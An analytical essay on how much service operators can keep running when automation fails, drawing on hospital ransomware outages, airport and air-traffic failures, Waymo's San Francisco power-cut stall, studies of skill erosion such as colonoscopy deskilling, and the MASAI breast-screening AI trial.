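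An accidental failure of the records system that left the scanners and laboratory running would better isolate the effects of working on paper. Researchers could compare the time from blood sample to result before and during the failure, and count medication errors. Deaths would be a poor measure for a failure of a few hours at one hospital, because there would be too few to compare.

The figures understate the harm in another respect, because they include attacks that didn't disrupt care. The University of Minnesota found disrupted care in 44% of attacks on American health-care organisations of all kinds. The share was nearly 75% for hospitals, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*. If the other quarter of hospital attacks did no harm, the average increase of 34–38% implies an increase of about 45–51% where care was disrupted.

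The harm probably depends a great deal on how long the service runs at the minimum. In 2017 the WannaCry attack infected more than 80 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, and some diverted ambulances and cancelled operations. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found no difference in mortality that week. The attack lasted less than 24 hours, and the hospitals recovered fairly quickly. A day of disruption may be much safer than a month of it, but the study could also have missed a small rise in deaths, which would be hard to detect over a single week.

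### What happens at the hospitals nearby

A hospital limits demand mainly by diverting ambulances. In the first week of an attack, the hospitals that McGlave and colleagues studied treated 26% fewer patients who came by ambulance. The whole fall in admissions was among emergency patients. An ambulance can take a heart-attack patient to another hospital, while a patient with a planned operation has a surgeon and a treatment plan at this one, even though the operation can usually wait.

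Neighbouring hospitals took nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at those hospitals. For these patients, the fallback was another hospital whose computers still worked. This arrangement spreads the disruption, however. Attacks hit only about 4% of American hospitals during the six years but affected a quarter of hospital markets.

Dameff and colleagues looked more closely at one case. On 1 May 2021 ransomware infected a group of four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. Their staff went back to paper, and the disruption lasted four weeks. Dameff and colleagues measured what happened at two emergency departments in a neighbouring group:

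| Measure | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median time in the department, for patients then admitted | 10.2 hours | 13.7 hours | 11.3 hours |
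| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan, suspected strokes | 19 minutes | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |

Visits rose by 15%, but the median wait rose by almost half and the number of people who gave up waiting more than doubled. The staff still protected the most urgent cases. Patients with a suspected stroke got their scans as quickly as before, even though confirmed strokes more than doubled.

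The stroke result is less reassuring than it looks because it measures time from arrival at the hospital. It leaves out the drive, which may have been a quarter of an hour longer for a diverted ambulance. Dameff and colleagues also had no comparison region, and visits were still 10% above their starting level in the four weeks after the attack, so some of the increase during the attack probably had another cause.

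Even so, the neighbours absorbed the patients at a tolerable cost. They could do so because their own computers were working.

### Failures at a shared supplier

Neighbouring services can't help if they depend on the same failed system. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper on radiology and radiation therapy, describes cyberattacks on a radiotherapy supplier whose cloud storage was used by more than 40 health systems. One of them, Yale New Haven Health, could not provide radiotherapy for more than a week and had to transfer over 200 cancer patients to other hospitals in the area, which could still treat them. If those hospitals had all used the same cloud storage, the patients would have had to travel much farther or wait.

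Transport had a similar failure in September 2025, when check-in software that many airlines shared stopped working at Brussels and other European airports. Passengers could not avoid the problem by switching airlines. Staff checked people in by hand, which was too slow for a full schedule, so Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of their departing flights.

Relative to normal traffic, that minimum is about six times as high as NATS's, but it still caused a lot of disruption. If half of a day's passengers lose their flights and airlines afterwards have 10% more seats than they need, finding seats for everyone takes five days. Some passengers will miss a funeral or a job interview, and a later seat won't help them. But waiting in a terminal is not physically dangerous for most people, and the airport did not have to make the flights that left less safe.

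Attacked hospitals ran at about 80% of normal volume, Brussels planned for about 50%, and NATS could process about 8% of its usual flight plans. Only the hospitals' failures led to a measured rise in deaths. The harm a fallback does therefore depends less on how many cases it handles than on what happens to the cases it delays and how well it treats the rest.

### Why losing a small part can cost so much

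A hospital's records system and an airport's check-in software each take up a small part of the budget, but losing one can do damage out of proportion to its cost. The model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) helps explain why. It treats the economy as a set of tasks that all have to get done. The tasks are "weak links", which means that a shortage of one limits the value of all the others. If a restaurant has ten cooks and one working oven, an eleventh cook won't produce many more roast dinners.

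The model's most important number is the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 1 or above, no single task is essential. As σ approaches 0, production requires tasks in fixed proportions, so the scarcest task limits total output.

Jones and Tonetti use the model to explain why AI might raise growth only slowly. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. If AI made software tasks infinitely productive, output would rise by only about 2% at σ = 0.5, because all other tasks would still take as long as before.

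The same model can be run in reverse for a failure. If a task accounts for a share s of output and its own output changes by a factor m, while the people and machines in every other task stay where they are, then:

new output ÷ old output = [(1 − s) + s × m^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Take a task worth 1% of the economy that falls to a tenth of its normal output, with σ = 0.2. The calculation goes as follows:

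1. The inner exponent, (σ − 1)/σ, is −4, and 0.1 to the power of −4 is 10,000.
2. One per cent of 10,000 is 100. Adding the 0.99 for the unaffected tasks gives 100.99.
3. The outer exponent is −¼, so the answer is 1 divided by the fourth root of 100.99, or about 0.32.

Total output falls by 68%, although only 0.9% of the economy's work has directly disappeared. A tenfold gain in the same task would raise output by just 0.25%. Two assumptions produce this contrast, which are the very low elasticity and the rule that nobody can move to help:

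| Elasticity (σ) | Tenfold gain in the task | Tenfold loss, nobody can move | Tenfold loss, people and machines can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.25% | −68% | −6% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | −39% | −5% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | −8% | −4% |

The appropriate elasticity is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in the January 2026 version of their paper and 0.3 in the March version. In July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the paper, gave the elasticity as 0.2. These values imply losses of 8%, 39% and 68% respectively from the same failure, so the 68% figure is too uncertain to treat as a forecast.

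The evidence for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks is reasonable but indirect. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than this, because businesses can also change which tasks they automate. They point out that the share of income paid for computers has fallen since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. A low elasticity predicts this, because the other tasks become scarce when computing is plentiful.

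The column in which nobody can move is more realistic for a failure lasting hours. NATS could not retrain baggage handlers as flight-data staff in an afternoon. Over several months, an economy could train people and build replacements, and the loss would fall towards the figure in the last column.

But a failure also does less damage when it is short. Six hours is 0.07% of a year, so even a 68% fall in output for six hours would reduce annual output by only about 0.05%. Much of that loss would be temporary, because a factory that stops on Monday can often work late on Tuesday. The model contains no queues, so it treats a postponed case as a lost one. It therefore describes a morning's flight delays poorly but is better suited to a hospital ward, where a patient who needs a drug now gets little benefit from a double dose tomorrow.

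Bayesian Investor thinks that robots will do nearly all economically important work by about 2030, and that the elasticity will stop mattering for growth once human labour is no longer the weak link. It would still matter for failures, because if robots did every task and the ones that delivered fuel stopped, the others would soon stop too. Jones (2026) similarly warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that "damaging one link in the chain can be very costly" if someone uses a powerful AI to hack the financial system.

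The model can also inform how high to set the floor, because the first increases reduce the loss by far the most. At σ = 0.3, with nobody able to move, a fallback that keeps the failed task at 10% of normal leaves the economy with a 39% loss. A 20% fallback reduces the loss to 14%, and a 50% fallback reduces it to less than 2%.

In the backlog formula, by contrast, each extra case handled per hour shortens the queue by the same amount, whether the fallback starts at 10% or 60%. An operator whose customers can wait might therefore reasonably decide that going from 10% to 20% isn't worth the money. But if many other activities stop without the service, that step could be the best investment available, and a full-size backup might add little more.

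### Which services can run at a low minimum

A low minimum is acceptable when delayed cases can safely wait until the service clears its backlog. Aircraft that haven't taken off, routine bank transfers and most planned scans can safely wait a few hours or even a day, but an emergency call can't wait even five minutes.

The harm depends on how long cases wait, which can be longer than the outage. In the earlier backlog example, a three-hour failure could leave a low-priority case waiting 24 hours. Cancer patients can probably miss one day of radiotherapy without much harm, but the attack in San Diego disrupted care for four weeks. A contingency plan that is safe for a day may be dangerous by the second week, so the operator needs to set a time for moving the remaining cases elsewhere.

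Some cases can't wait because the service has already started on them. Patients in a ward and aircraft in the air need nearly the normal standard of service throughout the failure, even if the operator accepts no new cases. For these services, the planned minimum should specify both how many new cases the fallback will take and what standard it will maintain for existing ones. A hospital could plan to accept almost no new patients for the first few hours, provided neighbouring hospitals have room, and put all its staff to work on the patients it already has.

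The second part is harder to achieve by limiting demand. A hospital that stops admitting patients still has a full ward of them, and their allergy records are on a computer system that nobody can open. It needs a separate copy of the records, monitors that work without the network, and enough staff who know how to treat patients using both.

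## Whether people can still deliver the planned minimum

When a hospital's computers stop, some of its staff may have to work on paper for the first time in years. If they work more slowly than the planners expected, the delivered floor is lower than the planned one. A rough estimate of the delivered floor is:

people available × cases each finishes in an hour × share of cases done correctly

Ten clerks who each finish two cases an hour can handle the planned 20 an hour. If only eight come in, each finishes 1.5 cases an hour, and they get a tenth of the cases wrong, they correctly finish 10.8 an hour. In the earlier backlog example, this would lengthen the recovery only from 21 hours to about 24, because even the planned rate was far below demand. The shortfall matters much more if 15 of the cases that arrive each hour are urgent. At 20 an hour the clerks can finish all the urgent cases,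 but at 10.8 they would have about 13 left after three hours.

### Too few people

An operator usually employs only enough people to handle the cases its automation can't. NATS's seven terminals at Swanwick, for example, were for correcting the occasional rejected flight plan. This level of staffing works while difficult cases turn up one at a time, but a single event can produce hundreds at once.

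On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals. Waymo's driverless taxis froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before they go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

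Waymo did not publish the number of requests, but an example with invented figures shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose a fleet crosses 6,000 junctions an hour and requests help at 1% of them, or 60 an hour. If the requests are independent, about 95% of hours will bring between 45 and 75, so staff who can answer 90 an hour would normally be enough. If a power cut raises the share to 10%, 600 requests arrive an hour. After ten minutes 85 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait nearly an hour. The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no further requests, but each of those cars may be blocking a lane.

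To answer 600 requests an hour, the operator would need nearly seven times as many staff, who would have little to do on most days. Waymo decided to reduce the number of requests instead. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the December failure, it began giving the cars more information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes sense if staff nearly always confirmed the car's choice. If they often corrected it, removing checks would reduce congestion but raise the risk of collisions. Waymo did not report how often staff corrected the cars.

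The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Some of the stalled taxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Staff might therefore have to free one car before another can move, which is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car separately. So a team that answers 90 requests an hour may clear far fewer than 90 cars in that time.

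Waymo eventually paused service in the area, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. During the pause, new passengers got no service.

### Too little practice

People who stop doing a job get worse at it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching the automation, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. And people usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

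People who take over also need to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such time, so the fallback may be slowest in the first half-hour, when the service most needs it.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand but their successors had not. A fallback could therefore work well for ten or twenty years and then get much worse as the older staff retire, without anyone changing the plan. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, which reviews three fields that depend on technology, concludes that the technology has become faster and more reliable but that the problems Bainbridge described in *Ironies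 of Automation* remain.

Bainbridge argued mostly from reasoning and examples. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for the effect in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated and calculated how closely this ranking matched people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. With more automation, people performed better while it worked (0.51, from 16 experiments) but worse when it broke down and they had to take over (−0.34, from nine). The second correlation was much stronger (−0.90) when researchers compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do, but this figure appears to come from just two experiments.

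These correlations show the direction of the effect but not its size, so an operator can't use them to calculate a floor. Most of the participants were students, and no experiment can reproduce ten years of disuse. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the meta-analysis, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system. But the practical advice to let people keep making some of the decisions is still sensible if they may one day have to make all of them.

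### Evidence from colonoscopy

Two studies measured what happened to doctors' performance on real patients. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths called polyps in the large bowel. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems help by marking possible polyps on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval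 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, about one in 17 left with an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three successive phases: before using AI, while using it, and after giving it up. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the rates in the two countries are not directly comparable:

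| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result is more alarming, but a rise in the number of colonoscopies could also explain it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study almost doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. All four centres introduced AI, so the study had no centre without it for comparison. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*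 (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also warned that other factors might have influenced the findings.

The Polish doctors' results with AI also suggest that something else changed. They found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier. Either exposure to AI harmed their performance more than its help could offset, or the patients and working conditions were different. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same before and after exposure to AI, so any growths the doctors missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

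If the decline was real, lack of practice is a poor explanation, because the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If they are right, having staff spend a tenth of the day on manual work might not be enough to keep their performance up.

The Norwegian study is larger and more reassuring, but it doesn't rule out some loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The order of the phases was fixed, so an unrelated improvement over time could have hidden a decline. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, also describes that study's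 results as reassuring.

On this evidence, a few months of using AI probably does little lasting damage to an experienced doctor's skill. Neither study can show what ten years of using it would do, or how well a doctor who trained with AI from the start would manage without it.

### Too little understanding

People can also forget how a process works while the software still produces the right answers, and nobody notices until the software is gone. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied this at a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For over a decade, the firm's accountants had used a program that tracked fixed assets, such as equipment, and calculated how much value they lost each year. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that didn't automate this work. The accountants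 then had to do the calculations themselves, typically in a spreadsheet. They found that they had lost some of the necessary expertise and thought they were likely to make mistakes.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing what something is from knowing how to do it. An accountant may be able to explain what writing off an asset means without remembering how to do it. A contingency manual that defines every term may therefore be little help to someone who has to complete the work by the end of the day. A later article, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), quotes an accountant on working with automation: "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things."

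The evidence from the Finnish firm is detailed but narrow. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 18 interviews, but in the first 13 only three people mentioned the discontinued program, and only two of them worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the change, and some of their complaints may have been about the extra work. The employees also found ways to cope, which is encouraging for a firm that has months to adjust, but an operator's staff can't relearn the job during a six-hour automation failure.

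Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, and that the danger arises when they remain accountable for work they no longer understand. An operator should therefore decide which skills its fallback needs and let the others go. It shouldn't expect the necessary skills to return when it switches off the software. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) thinks organisations often make this mistake, but cites the Finnish case in support, so the warning is not independent of that case.

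Staff also need to know that the automation has failed. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until the process is out of control. Bainbridge therefore thought that computers "should fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully. The service as a whole can still degrade gracefully, because people can continue it at a lower rate when a computer stops with a loud alarm.

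### When several things go wrong together

A plan based on one failure at a time may overestimate what people can deliver. In *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee (2018) interviewed 12 retired air traffic controllers in California with an average of 27 years on the job. They asked the controllers to imagine handling 20 aircraft in good conditions, then without datalink (which sends text messages to pilots), then with a thunderstorm, and then with both problems at once.

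The controllers said that they could usually deal with one problem, but that several together were much worse than the sum of their effects. One thought the difficulty grew exponentially. In a thunderstorm, for example, pilots ask to leave their routes, and the controller has to watch each of them more closely. If datalink then fails, the controller also has to give every instruction by voice. A tired controller responds more slowly to both problems. The controllers thought that small problems accumulating like this caused trouble more often than a total loss of radar.

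A tool can also become useless without breaking down, which Edwards and Lee call "functional failure". The controllers said that datalink would be inadequate in a thunderstorm even if it worked perfectly, because they would need to talk to the pilots directly. No alarm sounds, so nobody starts the contingency plan, even though the controller may have accepted more aircraft expecting the tool to help. Waymo's confirmation checks failed in a similar way, since each check could still work but there were too many at once for them to be useful.

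These interviews are good evidence of how problems combine, but they don't show how many aircraft a controller can handle when that happens. The controllers were volunteers who relied on memory and imagination. They had also spent their careers with less automation than their successors will have, so they may have been better at working without it.

### When working by hand succeeds

People have often kept a service running without its automation. In August 2023 NATS's controllers handled the reduced traffic without a reported safety incident attributable to the failure. In San Francisco, police officers directed traffic at junctions where the signals had gone dark. One of the retired controllers told Edwards and Lee that maintenance staff took the main radar display out of service one night in bad weather, when the controller had 17 or 18 flights to handle. The controller kept the aircraft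 apart using basic radar returns, but "just barely had the picture" and would have lost it by looking away.

In these cases people mostly used skills they also used on ordinary days. NATS's controllers separate aircraft every day, and in 2023 they still had their radar. A planned minimum is more believable when staff do familiar work with less help than when they have to do something the computer normally does alone. For example, checking a depreciation figure every month doesn't give an accountant practice in calculating it.

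Operators also made the work easier by reducing demand. The retired controllers described handling fewer aircraft when they went back to paper strips, which carry the details of each flight. San Francisco's emergency managers advised residents to stay at home. There was still gridlock across the city, so the police kept some traffic moving but could not move as much as the signals normally do. Manual operation can keep people safe and still deliver very little.

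### What drills can measure

Drills can help with practice and understanding. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but staff who must react quickly and accurately need a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

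Air traffic controllers get refresher training before the rainy season. Those Edwards and Lee interviewed thought it helped, but one said that only real bad weather brought the timing back. Neither Bainbridge nor Edwards and Lee measured how much drills increase the number of cases people can handle. Drills therefore plausibly work as training, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

The case for using drills to measure the delivered floor is stronger, because an operator can count what its staff finish. A walk through the plan in a meeting room won't provide this figure. The operator needs a timed exercise at the real load, which could work as follows:

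1. Choose a time without telling the staff, and use whoever is on duty, including at night and on public holidays.
2. Give them the recorded cases from a busy period, with all the corrections and missing details, while the automation continues to serve the real customers.
3. Allow only the equipment and records that would be available in a failure.
4. Continue for as long as the fallback is supposed to last, because tired people slow down.
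5. Record how long the first case takes to finish, how many they finish in each hour, how long urgent cases wait, and how many answers are wrong.
6. Repeat the exercise with a second problem, such as a broken printer or two absent colleagues.

The last step follows from the controllers' experience. Edwards and Lee observe that developers usually test new technology in normal conditions or with a single problem, so they can miss the combinations of problems that cause most trouble.

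The operator should plan around the slower results rather than the average. If five exercises produce 20, 18, 17, 14 and 11 cases an hour, the average is 16, but an operator that promised 16 would have fallen short in two of the five. Serious mistakes are harder to measure because they are rare. If the clerks complete 300 cases without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At 20 cases an hour, those 300 cases would take 15 hours, so the operator would have to combine the results of several exercises.

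Even a realistic exercise will probably overstate what staff can do in a real failure. Staff know that no patient or passenger depends on them, and recorded cases don't change in response to the failure. In a real failure, airlines keep revising their flight plans. A careful operator could occasionally have staff handle live cases by hand where a delay is harmless, with the automation ready to take over.

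The same exercise would show whether the members of a worker reserve, such as the one Price proposes, can still do the job. If they or the operator's own staff deliver only 11 cases an hour against a planned 20, the operator can train them, hire more people or buy better equipment. Until that works, the operator should lower the planned minimum to 11 and limit demand to match.

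## What minimum is acceptable once machines far outperform people

Suppose ten clerks together can reliably finish 20 cases an hour without the automation. If the service receives 90 cases an hour, they can handle 22% of them. If it grows to 900 cases an hour and keeps the same ten clerks, they can handle only 2.2%, even though they work as well as before.

This is a gap in volume, which an operator could in principle close by hiring. If the machine also handles each case better than a person would, there is a gap in quality too, which more hiring may not fix, because a hundred radiologists can all miss the same tumour.

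### The shrinking share

Suppose demand and the automation's capacity both grow tenfold, with capacity rising from 100 cases an hour to 1,000. A three-hour failure then leaves a backlog of (900 − 20) × 3 = 2,640 cases, which the restored system clears in 26.4 hours. Without the clerks, recovery would take 27 hours. They shorten it by only 36 minutes, compared with six hours when the service was small. The operator would need 100 clerks to keep handling 22% of demand.

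The percentage can exaggerate the problem, though, because it counts every case equally. Suppose that 15 of the original 90 cases an hour were urgent:

| | Original service | All work grows tenfold | Only routine work grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per hour | 90 | 900 | 900 |
| Urgent cases per hour | 15 | 150 | 15 |
| Share of all cases that ten clerks can handle | 22% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Share of urgent cases that they can handle | 100% | 13% | 100% |

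A bank's customers might check their balances ten times as often but pay their rent no more often than before. Its clerks could then still make every urgent payment during a failure. So an operator should compare its fallback's capacity with the number of urgent cases before considering what percentage of automated capacity it provides.

Demand often grows because automation has made room for it. In *Joint Cognitive Systems*, a book about how people and machines work together, Woods and Hollnagel (2006) describe a "law of stretched systems": organisations run their systems close to capacity, so they use an improvement to do more work, or to do it faster, instead of keeping the slack. This happens because lower prices attract customers, people who had given up on a long queue come back, and managers look for ways to fill idle capacity.

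The law is a generalisation from experience and gives no rate of growth. Its effect should be weaker where something other than the automation limits demand. For example, processing flight plans faster doesn't create many flights, because airlines still need aircraft, crews and runways. A service that used to turn people away or make them wait for months will probably grow much more.

How fast demand grows determines how quickly a contingency plan goes out of date. Growing at 20% a year, demand takes nearly 13 years to increase tenfold. Doubling every year, it takes just over three, and a plan that the operator reviews every three years could underestimate demand by a factor of eight.

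### A gap in quality: breast screening

The best measurement of a quality gap comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The AI scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 9 or less, and two read those scoring 10. On the higher-scoring scans the AI also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the scan themselves.

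Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, added the cancers that doctors diagnosed later, between screenings:

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
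| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The evidence is strong because the trial was large and randomized. It covered one region, one AI product and one make of scanner, so the results may differ elsewhere. The small difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance.

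The workload could fall further. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. If a service let AI clear nine tenths of its scans and had two radiologists read the rest, it would need only 0.2 readings per woman. If the AI then failed, its staff could double-read only about a tenth of the scans.

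In the MASAI trial, a software fault left 342 scans without an AI analysis, and those women received standard double reading. This took a little over 300 extra readings, a small load for radiologists who did more than 170,000 during the trial. A long outage would be much harder to cover at a hospital that had already cut its staff.

### Reading the scans without the AI

Suppose a hospital employs just enough radiologists for the AI-supported workload. In MASAI this was 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 for double reading. If the AI fails, the share of women whose scans the staff can double-read is:

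1.15 ÷ 2.07 = 56%

Of every 1,000 women due for screening, the hospital would screen about 560 and find 2.8 cancers, compared with 6.4 on a normal day. Most of this shortfall is delay, because the other 440 women can have their scans read later. But double reading finds 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women than reading with AI, so among the 560 women screened, the radiologists would miss about 0.8 cancers that they would have found with AI.

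The hospital could instead have one radiologist read every scan. One radiologist would probably find more than 56% of the cancers that two would, in which case the hospital would find more cancers straight away. However, Sweden invites most women for screening only every 18 months to two years, so a woman whose cancer was missed might wait that long for another scan.

Waiting for the AI may be better than either. Suppose that the harm is proportional to the delay in diagnosis, and that the cancers missed by hand come to light 18 months later. Reading 1,000 scans by hand then costs 1.4 × 18 = 25 months of delay in total. Waiting delays all 6.4 cancers by the length of the outage, so the two options are equal after:

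25 ÷ 6.4 = about 4 months

On these assumptions, a woman would do better to wait for the AI in any outage shorter than four months. Some missed cancers would cause symptoms much sooner than 18 months, but even if they were found after six months, waiting would still be better for the first five or six weeks.

The hospital doesn't have to choose, because it keeps the images. Its radiologists could read scans by hand during the outage, starting with the women at highest risk, and run the AI on the same images once it returns. Some women would then get a second letter that contradicts the first, but the hospital would catch many of the cancers its radiologists missed within weeks.

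The better the machine gets, the stronger the reason to have people handle only urgent cases during an outage and leave the rest until it returns. A stroke patient's brain scan is urgent, because a slightly worse reading now is far more useful than a perfect one tomorrow.

A hospital that keeps all its radiologists may end up with the same 56%. If it uses the time the AI saves to screen more women, as the law of stretched systems predicts, the staff who used to read about 53,000 women's scans can read about 95,000. When the AI fails, they can still double-read scans for about 53,000 women, but another 42,000 now depend on the service.

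### Three ways to define the accepted floor

A regulator could require the fallback to match competent people working without the machine. In breast screening, this would mean finding about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women. The rule is achievable, and such care is hard to call intolerable when women in MASAI's comparison group received it as recently as 2022. But the rule doesn't set how many women the fallback must cover, so a service that met the standard for only 2.2% of its cases would comply.

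A fallback held to a fixed human level of performance can also become more dangerous as the rest of the service adapts to the machine. Suppose a health service extends the interval between screenings from two years to three because AI catches more cancers. If radiologists then had to take over from the AI and read as well as they did in 2021, women would be at greater risk than they were that year, because a missed tumour would have an extra year to grow. The same problem could arise if evacuation plans relied on AI hurricane forecasts and forecasters had to go back to older models.

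In other tasks the human level may be too low to be useful. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a Microsoft system that diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies correctly, while experienced doctors were right less than a quarter as often. If the gap were as large with live patients, a fallback that met the human level would get most of these diagnoses wrong.

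The regulator could instead require a share of what the automation achieves, such as 80%. The floor would then rise as the service grew, and an operator could meet a share of volume by hiring. A share of quality is more awkward. In MASAI, 80% of the AI group's rate is 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, so standard double reading would narrowly fail. It would pass at 75%, but only until a better version of the AI found more than 6.6. The radiologists would then fail even though their work had not changed, and the hospital could comply only by buying a second machine or by using a less accurate one from the start.

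The result also depends on which measure the regulator chooses. Double reading found 78% as many cancers per 1,000 women as reading with AI, but its sensitivity was 92% as high and its specificity was the same. The two percentages differ because doctors diagnosed more cancers in total in the AI group, about 420 compared with 355 in the double-reading group, counting those that appeared between screenings. Women in the two groups should have had similar numbers of tumours, so the AI probably helped find some that would otherwise have gone undetected for more than two years, although chance may explain part of the difference. The value of finding them depends on how many would ever have harmed the patient. It is reassuring that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers.

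A limit on harm, like the British impact tolerance, avoids comparing people with machines. A hospital might decide that no woman with symptoms should wait more than two days for a result, and that no routine scan should wait more than four extra weeks. With 44% of scans going unread, an outage could last about nine weeks before reaching the routine limit. Under these limits, staff handle the urgent cases first and let the others wait, which is usually right.

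The hospital has to decide whether to measure harm against the AI or against the service women received before it. Double reading misses 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than the AI does, but no more than the earlier service did. A limit of ten extra missed cancers would therefore allow the hospital to read about 7,000 scans by hand if the baseline is the AI, and any number if it is the earlier service. A service that reads 1,000 scans a day would reach 7,000 in a week, while one ten times as large would reach it on the first day. If the limit were instead stated per 1,000 women, the larger service could miss ten times as many extra cancers as the smaller one over the same period.

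A hospital cannot measure missed cancers during an outage. The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women and two years of follow-up, and could not establish whether AI reduces the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. The hospital has to use a measure it can observe on the day, such as waiting times, and estimate in advance how that measure relates to harm.

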